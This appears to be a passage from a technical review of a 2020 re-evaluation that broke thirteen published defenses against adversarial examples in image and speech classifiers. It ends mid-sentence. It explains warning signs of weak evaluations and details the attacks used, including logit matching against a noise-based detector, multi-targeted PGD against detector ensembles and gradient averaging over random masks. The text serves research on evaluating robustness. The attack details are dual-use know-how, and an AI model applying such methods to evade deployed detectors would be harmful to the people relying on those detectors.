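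Verma and Swami published accuracy at increasing budgets, and it was still nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, where a ten-class model can do no better than random guessing, or 10%. Yet they wrote that accuracy dropped rapidly to near zero as the budget grew, and called this crucial evidence that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. They had run the right check, but they needed to look at where the curve ended as well as whether it fell.

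The cause of the 40% was in the code, which squashed each classifier's output to a number between 0 and 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax (which turns scores into probabilities), and took another logarithm for the cross-entropy loss. This chain is numerically unstable, which degrades the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing and the first logarithm and switched to the margin loss, which brought accuracy at 0.031 below 20%. Accuracy fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes separately, with five random starts each.

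The warning signs were less clear for the generative classifiers. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018) included what they called gradient masking sanity checks. In their main gradient-based experiments, the attacker could differentiate through the classifier but did not know about the detector, though other attacks did optimize over all the components. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that accuracy stayed above 0% even at budgets of 0.5 on MNIST and 25/255 on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence than the 40% above, because they do not say how far above 0% accuracy stayed, and an attack is not guaranteed to succeed at 25/255.

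Their first successful attack used random perturbations, and after a few thousand tries the MNIST model's accuracy had dropped below 50%. This worked mostly because the classifier draws random vectors each time it runs, and it mislabeled even a clean test image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly, unchanged, until the model got it wrong.

To find adversarial examples that worked reliably, they looked at the four terms that make up each class score and found that only one varied much between classes. Standard PGD on that term alone, averaged over more random draws, cut accuracy below 5% on both datasets. The detector still caught 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. A feature matching attack on the CIFAR-10 model succeeded every time, even with the detector in place. That model first passes the image through part of a pretrained network,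 so the attacker only has to change the image until that network's output resembles its output for a clean picture of another class. Everything computed afterward then looks normal, including the statistic that the detector checks.

Temporal Dependency detects adversarial recordings by comparing the transcript of a recording's first half with the beginning of the full transcript. The two should match for a normal recording but tend to differ for an adversarial one. The defense's designers tried three adaptive attacks, one of them very close to the attack that Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. That attack still had a low success rate with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker without a limit can replace the original recording entirely, so the low rate meant the attack was flawed. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to report the size of the change for unbounded attacks,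 because the success rate should always be 100%.

Tramèr and colleagues could not find the exact error because the designers had not released the attack code. The most important difference in their own version was that it pushed the transcript of the half recording toward the first letters of the phrase the attacker wanted, rather than toward the full recording's current transcript, which keeps changing during the attack. They also ran the attack for three cutting points at once so that it would work against a detector that picks the point at random.

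The Fourier defense had a different kind of impossible result. It measures attacks by the number of pixels changed (the ℓ0 norm), keeps only the image's largest frequency components, and classifies what is left. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, but Jacobsen and colleagues found in 2019 that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people see a different digit. The designers could not have known that figure because it was published after their defense, although such high accuracy with 55 changed pixels might have seemed suspicious anyway.

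The evaluation of the compression defense never attacked the defense itself. It used adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier and showed that compression restored correct classification. Tramèr and colleagues found that the compression step was already differentiable, so they ran an existing attack through it unchanged. The attack worked as well as it did on an undefended model.

### Results in the wrong order

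Some warning signs come from comparing two attack results in the same paper. Mixup Inference blends the input with each of 15 randomly chosen images, using 60% input and 40% other image, and averages the logits of the blends. On the strongest model, accuracy was 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense and roughly 57% under the designers' adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues expect a good adaptive attack to do substantially better than one that ignores the defense, so they took the small gap as a warning sign.

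The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times without accounting for the blending, then averaged the resulting adversarial examples. Each run had failed, so there was no reason to expect the average to succeed. The paper's appendix described a better attack, but the source code showed that the designers had used this one. Tramèr and colleagues moved the averaging inside the attack, so that every PGD step used the gradient of the whole blending procedure with newly drawn images. Fifty steps removed nearly all of the claimed gain, and the true accuracy may be lower still, because they stopped there to save computation.

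Ensemble Diversity is the only one of the thirteen defenses that a standard attack broke without being redesigned. The defense changes only how the networks are trained, and nothing in it should mask gradients. Its designers tested it against many attacks, but three of them, PGD, BIM and MIM, are closely related. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and Carlini and colleagues warn in their guidelines that running both adds little.

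The ensemble's reported results were odd in two ways. At a budget of 0.02, it beat a state-of-the-art adversarially trained model by 30.4% to 27.8%, which the main text did not mention. BIM also tended to be a stronger attack than PGD. The attack settings probably explain this. The designers ran 10 steps of size ε/10, so a pixel could move by at most ε in total. BIM starts from the original image, so it can just reach the edge of the budget on its last step. PGD starts from a random point and may need to travel up to 2ε to reach the opposite edge.

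Tramèr and colleagues changed one setting after another:

| Attack on Ensemble Diversity, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| PGD with steps three times larger | 26% |
| Also 50 steps | 20% |
| Also 250 steps | 10% |
| Also three random starts | 7% |
| Another attack, which follows the decision boundary, on the remaining images | 0% after repeats |

A check for convergence would have exposed this one immediately.

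*Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, by Hu and colleagues, had a subtler inconsistency. Its detector accepts an image only if random noise barely changes the model's probabilities and a gradient attack needs few steps to change the label. At a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% with the margin loss. Success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points.

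The designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient. The cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller when a model is confident than when it is undecided, so an attack that starts at a confident prediction hardly moves. The margin loss did better because its gradient varies far less, usually by no more than a factor of ten. The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the sign out on purpose. The detector used the same code to count steps, and Tramèr and colleagues think the defense would probably have been stronger with the standard version.

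Hu and colleagues had also built an adaptive attack, but it summed four loss terms, two of them not differentiable, and weighted only one of the four, so one term could easily dominate the others. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense without a combined loss. They first made an adversarial example that the model was very confident about, which passes the noise test but lies too far from the boundary. Then they used binary search along the line between it and the original image to find a point that passed both tests.

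### k-Winners-Take-All

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident, according to their designers. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) set out to mask gradients deliberately in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. Because adversarial examples seemed impossible to remove without losing accuracy, they looked for a network whose adversarial examples would be "evasive rather than eliminated".

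Neural networks apply an activation function to the output of each layer, most often ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *y* is the output of the whole layer. In the version with the best results, *k* is a tenth of the layer's size. Take a layer with four outputs, (5, 3, 2.99, 1), and *k* = 2. The function passes on (5, 3, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 3.01, the function passes on (5, 0, 3.01, 0), and the next layer suddenly receives its input from a different neuron. Its output jumps, which can change the winners in later layers too.

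Xiao and colleagues proved that in a randomly initialized layer these jumps get closer together as the layer gets wider, so in a wide network almost any small step crosses one. Training still works because different training images activate nearly separate sets of neurons, and a weight update changes the winners for only a few images at a time. Xiao and colleagues also gave reasons to expect BPDA to fail. They knew of no smooth function that imitates the network, and approximating every layer would accumulate errors.

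They tested an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.031:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| MIM (PGD with momentum), 20 steps | 50.7% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 51.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.4% |
| DeepFool, another gradient attack | 70.4% |
| Examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 67.2% |
| Examples transferred from a different network (VGG) | 73.4% |

The same network with ReLU kept 43.6% accuracy under its strongest attack. (Tramèr and colleagues give the claim as 50.0%.) Xiao and colleagues knew that black-box attacks often beat white-box attacks on models with masked gradients. They checked for this and reported that it did not happen, so the defense appeared to pass.

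The check could reveal little here because all the black-box attacks were transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that these are often weak, since two networks trained from different random starting weights may work quite differently inside. In the defense paper's own tests on networks without adversarial training, examples made on one ReLU network cut a second copy's accuracy to 4.8%. Examples transferred between two copies of the k-Winners-Take-All network left accuracy at 71.2%, although attacking the network directly cut it to 13.1%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also calls the original transfer attack weak and not adaptive, and notes that the designers did not consider a black-box attacker who has the training data and can query the model.

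The evaluation included neither attacks that query the defended model itself nor a curve of accuracy against budget. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps and found that the loss jumped up and down and that adversarial examples appeared seemingly by chance. They then plotted the difference between the correct logit and the largest other logit along a random direction. The difference moved from one plateau to another several times within a change of 0.1%.

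This makes the gradient misleading, but an attacker can still find the right direction without it. Suppose the loss falls by 1 as the attacker crosses each plateau and jumps up by 3 at its edge. The gradient points backward wherever it exists, even though the loss rises by 2 per plateau. The loss ten plateaus ahead is therefore 40 higher than the loss ten plateaus behind, so an attacker who compares the two will move in the right direction.

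The successful attack worked on the same principle. At every step it estimated the slope by averaging over 20,000 small random changes to the image, much as EOT averages over a defense's randomness, although this defense is not random. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the new activation had removed most of the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. Adversarial training needs an attack that finds adversarial examples for the network to learn from, and the 8-step PGD that Xiao and colleagues used in training presumably missed them, as did the attack they used for testing.

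Whether this counts as a missed warning sign depends partly on how the term is defined. No result in the paper failed a check that the designers ran. But they stated in the abstract that the function purposely invalidates the gradient, and they plotted the jagged loss surface to explain its success. Anyone who had read the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients had reason to expect that a better attack existed.

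### Counting the signs

Seven of the thirteen papers reported a result that should have cast doubt on the attack. Their defenses were error-correcting codes, generative classifiers, Temporal Dependency, the Fourier defense, Mixup Inference, Ensemble Diversity and Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The count rises to eight on a less strict reading that includes ME-Net, whose custom attacks did worse than the general one, and to nine if k-Winners-Take-All's openly declared intention also counts.

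In their case studies, Tramèr and colleagues report no adaptive test for four of the thirteen defenses: the Fourier defense, error-correcting codes, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy and EMPIR. Their summary puts the number with an adaptive test at nearly all of the thirteen, but nine is only a clear majority. The nine also include Ensemble Diversity, whose designers ran only standard attacks because nothing in the defense seemed to call for more. EMPIR could arguably be counted as adaptively tested, because its designers used a BPDA-style gradient.

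Two of the four papers without an adaptive test, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy and EMPIR, reported no suspicious result either. In Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, each class has a fixed target vector, and the network picks the class whose target is closest to its output. The paper's attack used the usual cross-entropy loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which makes that loss very hard to optimize. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy from 24% to 18%. Pulling the output directly toward each wrong target in turn reduced it to under 0.5%. For EMPIR, averaging the probabilities of the three networks and running PGD for 100 steps was enough to break it, though that loss isn't consistent, since the attacker needs to fool only two of the three.

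Of the thirteen papers, only The Odds are Odd and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training had an adaptive evaluation and no visible warning sign. A reviewer who rejected every paper with a suspicious result, declared gradient masking or no adaptive test would have rejected the other eleven.

This evidence has limits. The people who judged the signs were looking for flaws, and three of the four had helped write the 2019 guidelines. Some signs also took experience to recognize. For instance, the guidelines have no item on comparing the cross-entropy and margin losses. More importantly, no defense in the study survived, so the study can't show how often sound evaluations also contain odd results.

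At least two of the thirteen defenses were public before the first version of the guidelines, dated February 18, 2019, although some later papers say all thirteen came after it. The Fourier defense appeared at NeurIPS 2018, and Li and colleagues first posted their generative classifiers in February 2018. Temporal Dependency appeared at ICLR in May 2019, and The Odds are Odd, ME-Net, Ensemble Diversity and the final version of the generative classifiers paper appeared at ICML that June. Conferences collect papers months in advance, so most of the experiments in those five papers probably predate the guidelines as well.

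Only seven papers, from NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020, clearly came after the guidelines, which did not obviously help them. The seven include three of the four papers with no adaptive test, and also the one with nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The 2018 study of obfuscated gradients had listed this large-budget check before the 2019 guidelines.

### A fault of method

Tramèr and colleagues sorted their attacks under six themes, and counted how many of the thirteen defenses illustrate each.

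- Attack the whole defense, or something close to it, including any preprocessing (seven defenses).
- Find the components that decide the outcome and aim at those (six).
- Change the objective to make the attack easier, for example by targeting one wrong class at a time or by feature matching (six).
- Make sure the loss is consistent (five).
- Try different ways of optimizing the loss, with enough steps and restarts (five).
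- Use a strong adaptive attack during adversarial training, since a weak one can leave the model worse off than ordinary adversarial training (three).

A more general theme, common to all of them, is to keep the attack simple. Every successful attack was simpler than the adaptive attack in the defense's original paper. A simple attack that fails is easier to diagnose than a four-term loss, which could fail for many reasons. The themes can't be applied mechanically, though, because the first two conflict. The attacker still has to decide whether a given component belongs in the attack or hinders it.

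The 2018 re-evaluation needed new techniques such as BPDA. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues used only tools from the existing literature and concluded that the problem with defense evaluations was methodological, not technical. Their case studies mostly support this. Ensemble Diversity is a partial exception, because the boundary-following attack that fully broke it did not exist when the defense was published, but PGD had already reduced its accuracy to 7%.

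Designers often took an attack that had broken an earlier defense and ran it unchanged on their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that attack papers are partly to blame, because they usually showed only the version that worked and left out how the researchers had found it and what they had tried before. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their failed attempts along with the successful ones.

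## How were the defenses with few or no warning signs broken?

Of the thirteen defenses, The Odds are Odd and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training showed the fewest warning signs. ME-Net is a borderline case because its evaluation was long and careful but included one odd result, which its designers interpreted as a good sign. The attacks that broke the first two were designed by first asking what an image must look like to get past the defense. A simpler fix to how the attack handled randomness broke ME-Net.

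### The Odds are Odd

Adding a little random noise to an ordinary photograph hardly changes a good classifier's scores. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, found that noise changes the scores of adversarial examples much more, and they built a detector based on this difference.

Their explanation was that an adversarial example lies very close to the photograph it came from. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, that distance was about 0.075 times the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. The adversarial example therefore sits in a narrow region of the wrong class, almost surrounded by the right class, and noise tends to push it back. The push is usually too weak to restore the right label, so adding noise is not much of a defense by itself, but the push can be seen in the logits.

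Let *y* be the class that the model predicts, *i* any other class and *z* the logits. The detector adds noise δ to the image many times and measures how much *i* gains on *y* on average:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[(z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y)-(z(x)_i-z(x)_y)\big]$$

If the gain exceeds a threshold for any class *i*, the detector rejects the image. The full version also rescales each gain by its mean and spread on training images, but this makes no difference to the attack. The designer sets the thresholds on clean images to limit the false-positive rate, the share of clean images that the detector rejects. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a detector that rejects every image also catches every attack.

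Roth and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with several attacks:

| Attack | Network | Attacks detected | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 7-layer network | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 7-layer network | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| PGD averaged over 100 noisy copies, ℓ∞ | Wide ResNet | 71.4% | 4.5% |

The detection rate for ordinary PGD hardly moved between 10 and 1,000 steps, so the attack had converged. For the adaptive attack in the last row, Roth and colleagues used EOT with the detector's own noise, reasoning that an attacker who knows about the noise will look for changes that work on average under it. The 71.4% detection rate looked strong because Carlini and Wagner had used the same method in 2017 against the dropout detector, which then caught only 2% of attacks.

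They also tried other variants, including backpropagating through the statistic itself, and report that EOT worked best. That is surprising, since differentiating the test seems the most direct way to defeat it. They mention that variant only in passing, so it is hard to say what went wrong. Perhaps the attack had trouble fooling the classifier and lowering the statistic at the same time.

Tramèr and colleagues put the lack of a clear warning sign down partly to how little the paper reported beyond detection rates.

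#### Two ways to get caught

They made progress by rearranging the statistic into two terms:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i-z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1\ \text{(noise)}}+\underbrace{z(x)_y-z(x)_i}_{s_2\ \text{(confidence)}}$$

The confidence term *s*₂ is the predicted class's lead over class *i* without noise. The noise term *s*₁ is the average lead of class *i* over the predicted class under noise, so it is normally negative, but it becomes positive if noise often flips the label. An image gets past the detector only if the sum of the two terms is small.

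Here are some made-up values for one pair of classes, with a threshold of 3:

| Image | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | Sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | −7 | 8 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | −18 | 30 | 12 | Rejected |
| Carlini–Wagner | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | −24 | 30 | 6 | Rejected |

PGD keeps increasing the loss for as long as the budget allows, and the loss grows with confidence in the wrong label. It therefore ends at an image that the model classifies with far more confidence than real photographs, and noise removes much of that confidence. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest successful change, so it stops just across the decision boundary. Its confidence term is tiny, but noise easily pushes the image back across the boundary.

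EOT lowers *s*₁ because it favors images that keep their wrong label under noise, but it does nothing to stop *s*₂ from growing. The adaptive attack therefore targeted only half of the statistic, which may explain why the detection rate fell from 99.1% to 71.4% but no further.

A measurement in the defense paper also suggests that PGD was overshooting. Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial examples lay an average of 0.37 from the nearest decision boundary in ℓ2 distance, against 0.27 for clean images. They reported this to show that the detector was not just flagging images close to a boundary.

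#### Logit matching

The attacker needs an image with a wrong label, about as much confidence as an ordinary photograph, and about as much resistance to noise. Ordinary photographs of other classes have all of these, so Tramèr and colleagues copied one. To attack a picture of a dog, the attacker could take any clean picture *x_t* of, say, a truck, and record its ten logits. PGD then searches within the budget for a changed dog picture *x′* that has nearly the same ten logits, by minimizing

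$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This is a form of feature matching, which can copy the activations of any layer of a network. Any statistic a detector computes from the copied activations alone will look normal, because it would look normal for the truck. The attacker doesn't have to know which statistic the detector uses, or balance a classifier loss against a detector loss.

The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. Roth and colleagues had also proposed a version with ten kinds of noise, which needs thousands of noisy evaluations to classify one image, and that version caught 10%. With ten kinds of noise, a clean image has more chances to cross a threshold, so the thresholds have to be looser to keep the false-positive rate the same.

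Some images were still caught because the attack had matched the logits at *x′* only, which takes care of *s*₂. The noise term depends on the logits around *x′*. Tramèr and colleagues therefore applied EOT to the matching objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\|z(x'+\delta)-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

Detection fell to 0%, with the classifier still fooled every time. The detector was now rejecting clean photographs more often than adversarial ones.

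Both teams used PGD and averaged over the detector's noise, but they averaged different losses, which accounts for the gap between 71.4% and 0%. The defense started from a conjecture that "common adversarial attacks" find changes that stop working when noise is added. This was accurate for the attacks people were using, but a white-box robustness claim also has to cover uncommon ones.

Hosseini and colleagues had independently presented a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (July 2019), five months after the defense came out. Because two groups found much the same weakness, the break is less likely to have depended on a quirk of one implementation.

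Logit matching works only if an attacker can steer the model's logits freely with small changes to the input, and Tramèr and colleagues note that this is hard on adversarially trained models. They expect the attack to fail against a robust classifier that also uses the noise test, but they leave open how strong that combination would be.

### Asymmetrical Adversarial Training

Adversarial training has held up better than most defenses. *GAT* (generative adversarial training), by Yin, Kolouri and Rohde, extended it from classifiers to detectors. The re-evaluation calls this defense Asymmetrical Adversarial Training.

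For a problem with *K* classes, the defense trains *K* detectors, *h*₁ to *h_K*, each of which gives an image a single score. The dog detector should give a high score to dogs and a low score to everything else, including a cat that an attacker has altered to raise its dog score. For a training image *x* of class *y*, training therefore does two things:

$$\text{raise } \sigma(h_y(x)),\qquad \text{lower } \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\sigma(h_i(x+\delta))\ \text{ for every } i\neq y$$

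The function σ maps a score to a number between 0 and 1. The name presumably comes from the difference between the two halves, since each detector trains on clean images of its own class and attacked images of all other classes.

These detectors can classify images in two ways. The integrated classifier takes a label from an ordinary network, called the base classifier, and scores the image with only that label's detector. It rejects the image if the score is below a threshold. The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is below the threshold.

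#### Why it looked sound

Tramèr and colleagues initially expected the defense to resist their attacks, and they write that its designers "seemed to have done everything right". The defense consists of standard networks with nothing that should mask gradients. The designers had attacked the detectors in isolation with standard attacks and then written a loss for the complete defense. They had also run an unbounded attack that maximized one detector's score, which produced recognizable pictures of that detector's class. Adversarially trained classifiers behave the same way, so this was good evidence that the detectors had learned something real about each class.

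What remained was the choice of loss. Against the generative classifier, the designers' attack maximized

$$L(x',y)=\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x')$$

which is the highest score that any wrong detector gives. It seems reasonable, because a successful attack does need a high score from a wrong detector. But the score also has to be higher than the true class's score, and *h_y* appears nowhere in the loss.

A three-class example shows the consequence. Let the true class be 0 and the rejection threshold 1, and suppose that the budget contains both image A and image B:

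| Image | *h*₀ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Original loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Class 0, correct |
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | Class 0, correct |
| B | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | Class 1, accepted: the attack succeeds |

A perfect optimizer would produce A, which raises every detector's score at once and has twice the loss of B, and the evaluator would count the image as robust. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an attack with an unlimited budget could raise all the scores by the same amount and never change the label. The cross-entropy example of Xia and colleagues fails in much the same way, but the faulty loss there was off the shelf, whereas here the designers wrote the loss specifically for their own defense.

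The attack on the integrated classifier had two stages:

$$L=\begin{cases}\text{margin loss of the base classifier} & \text{while its label is still } y\\ \text{highest score among the wrong detectors} & \text{once its label is wrong}\end{cases}$$

The first line fools the base classifier. The second is supposed to get the image past the detector, but it raises the score of whichever detector for a wrong class is highest. Suppose the base classifier now predicts class 1, the threshold is 2, and the detector scores are (−2, 0, 1). The attack targets detector 2 because it scores highest, and may raise its score to 4. But the defense checks only detector 1, which still gives 0, so it rejects the image.

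#### The multi-targeted attack

One could fix the second line by maximizing the output of the detector for whichever class the base classifier currently predicts. Tramèr and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because if the prediction changes from class 1 to class 2 halfway through the attack, the progress on detector 1 is lost.

They fixed the wrong class in advance instead. For a target class *t*, let *s* stand for the scores that decide the label: the base classifier's logits in the integrated version, and the detector scores in the generative one. The new loss is

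$$M_t(x')=s_t(x')-\max_{i\neq t}s_i(x'),\qquad L(x',t)=\begin{cases}M_t(x') & \text{if } M_t(x')<\kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

*M_t* is the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class in the base classifier. The attack raises that lead to a small constant κ, so that the wrong label isn't too fragile. From then on it raises only the target's detector score, because the defense doesn't check how confident the base classifier is.

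In the three-class example, with target 1 and κ = 0.1, image A now has a loss of −1 and image B a loss of 2, so the optimizer picks B. More generally, if the rejection threshold is at least κ, the new loss, unlike the original ones, reaches the threshold only when the label is *t* and the detector accepts the image.

The attacker cannot know beforehand which wrong class is easiest to reach, so the attack tries them all. On CIFAR-10 that means nine runs of 100 PGD steps for each image, and the attacker keeps the best result. Gowal and colleagues had proposed this multi-targeted attack so that PGD would not get stuck pursuing a poor choice of target class. Here it also made the loss easier to write, because the attack needs both a wrong label and a good score from the detector for that label. That goal is awkward to express as a single smooth loss when any wrong label will do, but easy once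 the label is fixed.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the designers' own pretrained CIFAR-10 detectors at a budget of 8/255, with thresholds that reject 5% of clean images:

| Version | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Generative classifier | 55% | 37% |

The generative classifier's 37% is real robustness by the standards of 2020, though less than ordinary adversarial training achieves. Tramèr and colleagues thought it was unlikely to fall much further.

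They suspect that the training procedure is partly responsible. It keeps the wrong detectors' scores low on attacked images but does nothing to keep the right detector's score, *h_y*, high. An attacker can therefore succeed by lowering *h_y*. The original loss for the generative classifier left out *h_y*, so the evaluation did not target this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training every detector on attacked images, including the detector of the true class.

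The latest version of *GAT* (2019) is from October 2022, more than two years after the re-evaluation. Its abstract still describes the method as able to withstand norm-constrained white-box attacks.

### ME-Net

PGD adds a fine, carefully arranged pattern to an image. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) deletes pixels at random to try to destroy this pattern, then reconstructs the image from the remaining pixels.

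The restoring step is matrix estimation, which recommendation systems use to guess how a customer would rate a film from their other ratings. It works when a table of numbers has a simple overall structure, as photographs do. When CIFAR-10 images are treated as matrices and broken down into basic patterns, the vast majority need fewer than five patterns to account for 90% of their content. Matrix estimation restores this broad structure and should lose most of the fine detail, including what the attacker added.

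During training, ME-Net makes ten randomly masked versions of each image, reconstructs them and trains on the results. At test time, it applies one random mask to the image, reconstructs it and classifies the result. A designer can also add adversarial training.

#### A thorough evaluation with one odd result

The reconstruction step has no useful gradient, so Yang and colleagues used BPDA, which replaced that step with the identity function on the backward pass. They ran 1,000 steps, where earlier papers had stopped at about 40, and also tested random restarts. They tried three black-box attacks as well (examples transferred from a separately trained copy, the Boundary Attack and the gradient-free SPSA attack), which left accuracy between 87% and 94%. BPDA left 40.8%, so the white-box attack was much stronger than the black-box attacks, as expected.

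Without adversarial training, ME-Net kept 40.8% accuracy under white-box attack, far more than the other preprocessing defenses in the comparison. Thermometer encoding kept 0.0%, PixelDefend 9.0%, and total variation minimization (which smooths the image) 0.4%. With adversarial training, ME-Net kept 52.8%, while a network of the same design with adversarial training alone kept 45.0%.

Yang and colleagues then designed two adaptive attacks. The approximate-input attack runs ME-Net's preprocessing, finds an adversarial change for the reconstructed image and applies that change to the original. The projected attack restricts the BPDA gradient to the image's few main patterns, because ME-Net preserves them.

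| Attack, 1,000 steps | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 40.8% | 52.8% |
| Approximate input | 41.5% | 62.5% |
| Projected BPDA | 64.9% | 74.7% |

ME-Net's designers concluded that it was robust to adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the same numbers that these were not the right adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the whole pipeline can always run plain BPDA, so if a custom attack does worse than BPDA, the customization has weakened it.

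That is a weaker warning than 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. It shows a problem with the two custom attacks, but not with BPDA's 40.8%, the number the claim was based on. Nobody had yet tried a good adaptive attack. ME-Net is therefore a borderline case.

#### Averaging over the masks

BPDA handled the step without a gradient but not the random masks. Each gradient was correct for one mask, but the next evaluation drew another. Restarts don't help much, because every restart follows equally noisy gradients. The Boundary Attack and SPSA could not reveal the problem either, since both do poorly against randomized defenses.

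Tramèr and colleagues began by reproducing the original attack. They used models that reconstruct images with a faster matrix estimation method than the main one in the paper, and 200 steps of BPDA left them with 35% accuracy, or 50% with adversarial training. That was consistent with the published results, so their own setup was not the cause of what came next. They then computed the gradient for 40 different random masks at every step and followed the average:

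| Attack | ME-Net | ME-Net with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 35% | 50% |
| BPDA with EOT, 40 masks per step | 15% | 32% |

The same attack cut the accuracy of a model trained with the paper's slower, main reconstruction method to 13%. Tramèr and colleagues did not test the slower method with adversarial training, which would have taken about ten years of processor time.

The adversarially trained ME-Net had 32% robust accuracy, while the same network reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone. As with k-Winners-Take-All, the attack used in training, BPDA without averaging, was probably too weak.

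They wanted to know why the attack had left the ordinarily trained model at 15% and not 0%. ME-Net sometimes gets an unattacked image wrong because of an unlucky mask, and this instability may also make it harder to build an adversarial example that works reliably. They also found a problem with BPDA's use of the identity function, which is a good stand-in only if preprocessing returns roughly the original image. The faster reconstruction method returned something close to the masked image, with the holes still in it. But when they applied the approximation only to the reconstruction step and differentiated through the mask properly, the attack got slightly worse.

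Then they removed the preprocessing and attacked the bare network. At 8/255 they could not get its accuracy below 10%, although it had not been trained on adversarial examples. Its gradients also looked meaningful to people, as those of adversarially trained networks do. ME-Net's training on masked and reconstructed images does seem to make a network's features slightly more robust, which probably explains most of the remaining 15% accuracy.

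The ME-Net project page of Yang and colleagues presents the original BPDA results, with up to 1,000 steps, among its main findings. At least two of these three teams must have confirmed the attacks on their defenses in direct replies, since only one of the thirteen did not.

### What a generic check could not supply

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training would probably have passed all the sanity checks. More steps bring an attack closer to the maximum of the loss it uses, and the unbounded attacks on the defense's detectors had produced recognizable pictures of the wrong class, which the defense would presumably have accepted. ME-Net passed the comparison with black-box attacks, and its BPDA attack ran for 1,000 steps.

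It is less clear whether *The Odds are Odd* showed warning signs. Roth and colleagues did not attack the detector with black-box methods, and *Beware the Black-Box* reported in 2020 that no such work was known. Checks at large perturbation budgets might have revealed something if someone had run them on the classifier and detector together. An attacker with an unlimited budget can submit an untouched photograph of a different class, which the detector would reject only about one time in twenty. PGD does not find such photographs, and instead produces images that the classifier labels with ever more confidence, which are easier to detect.

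The defense paper contains a hint of this. Roth and colleagues tested PGD that ignored the detector and found that, over the range of budgets they tried, the detection rate rose fast enough to make up for the classifier's falling accuracy, so a larger budget gained the attacker almost nothing. They presented this as a strength. Tramèr and colleagues do not list it as a warning sign, and it is easier to recognize as one after learning how the defense was broken.

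Even a failed check, though, would have shown only that a better attack existed, without suggesting that the attack should copy the logits of a truck. The sanity checks test how well an attack optimizes its objective, not whether the objective is right. For The Odds are Odd and Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, the objective was wrong, and finding the right one depended on details of each defense that no general checklist could include. The first defense's test compares two sets of logits, and the second's looks up a single detector.

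Breaking ME-Net took less insight. A general rule to average the gradient whenever a defense draws random numbers would have been enough. The 2018 study from which ME-Net's designers took BPDA had also introduced EOT, which does this averaging, for randomized defenses. But the rule isn't always enough. Roth and colleagues followed it, averaging over 100 noisy copies at every step, and still reported a detection rate of 71.4% for a detector whose rate could be brought to zero.

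## Did detectors and test-time defenses published later hold up?

Since Tramèr and colleagues posted their thirteen attacks in February 2020, re-evaluations have concentrated on two kinds of defense that are awkward to attack. A detector forces the attacker to fool two models at once, and a test-time defense changes the image or the model for every input.

### Two conditions and one loss

To get past a detector, an image needs a wrong label and also a detector score below the rejection threshold. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this is harder than fooling a classifier alone. An ordinary PGD attack has one difficult goal, the wrong label, which becomes the loss, and one easy limit, the budget, which the attacker enforces by clipping. A detector adds a second difficult goal.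 The usual workaround adds the two goals together:

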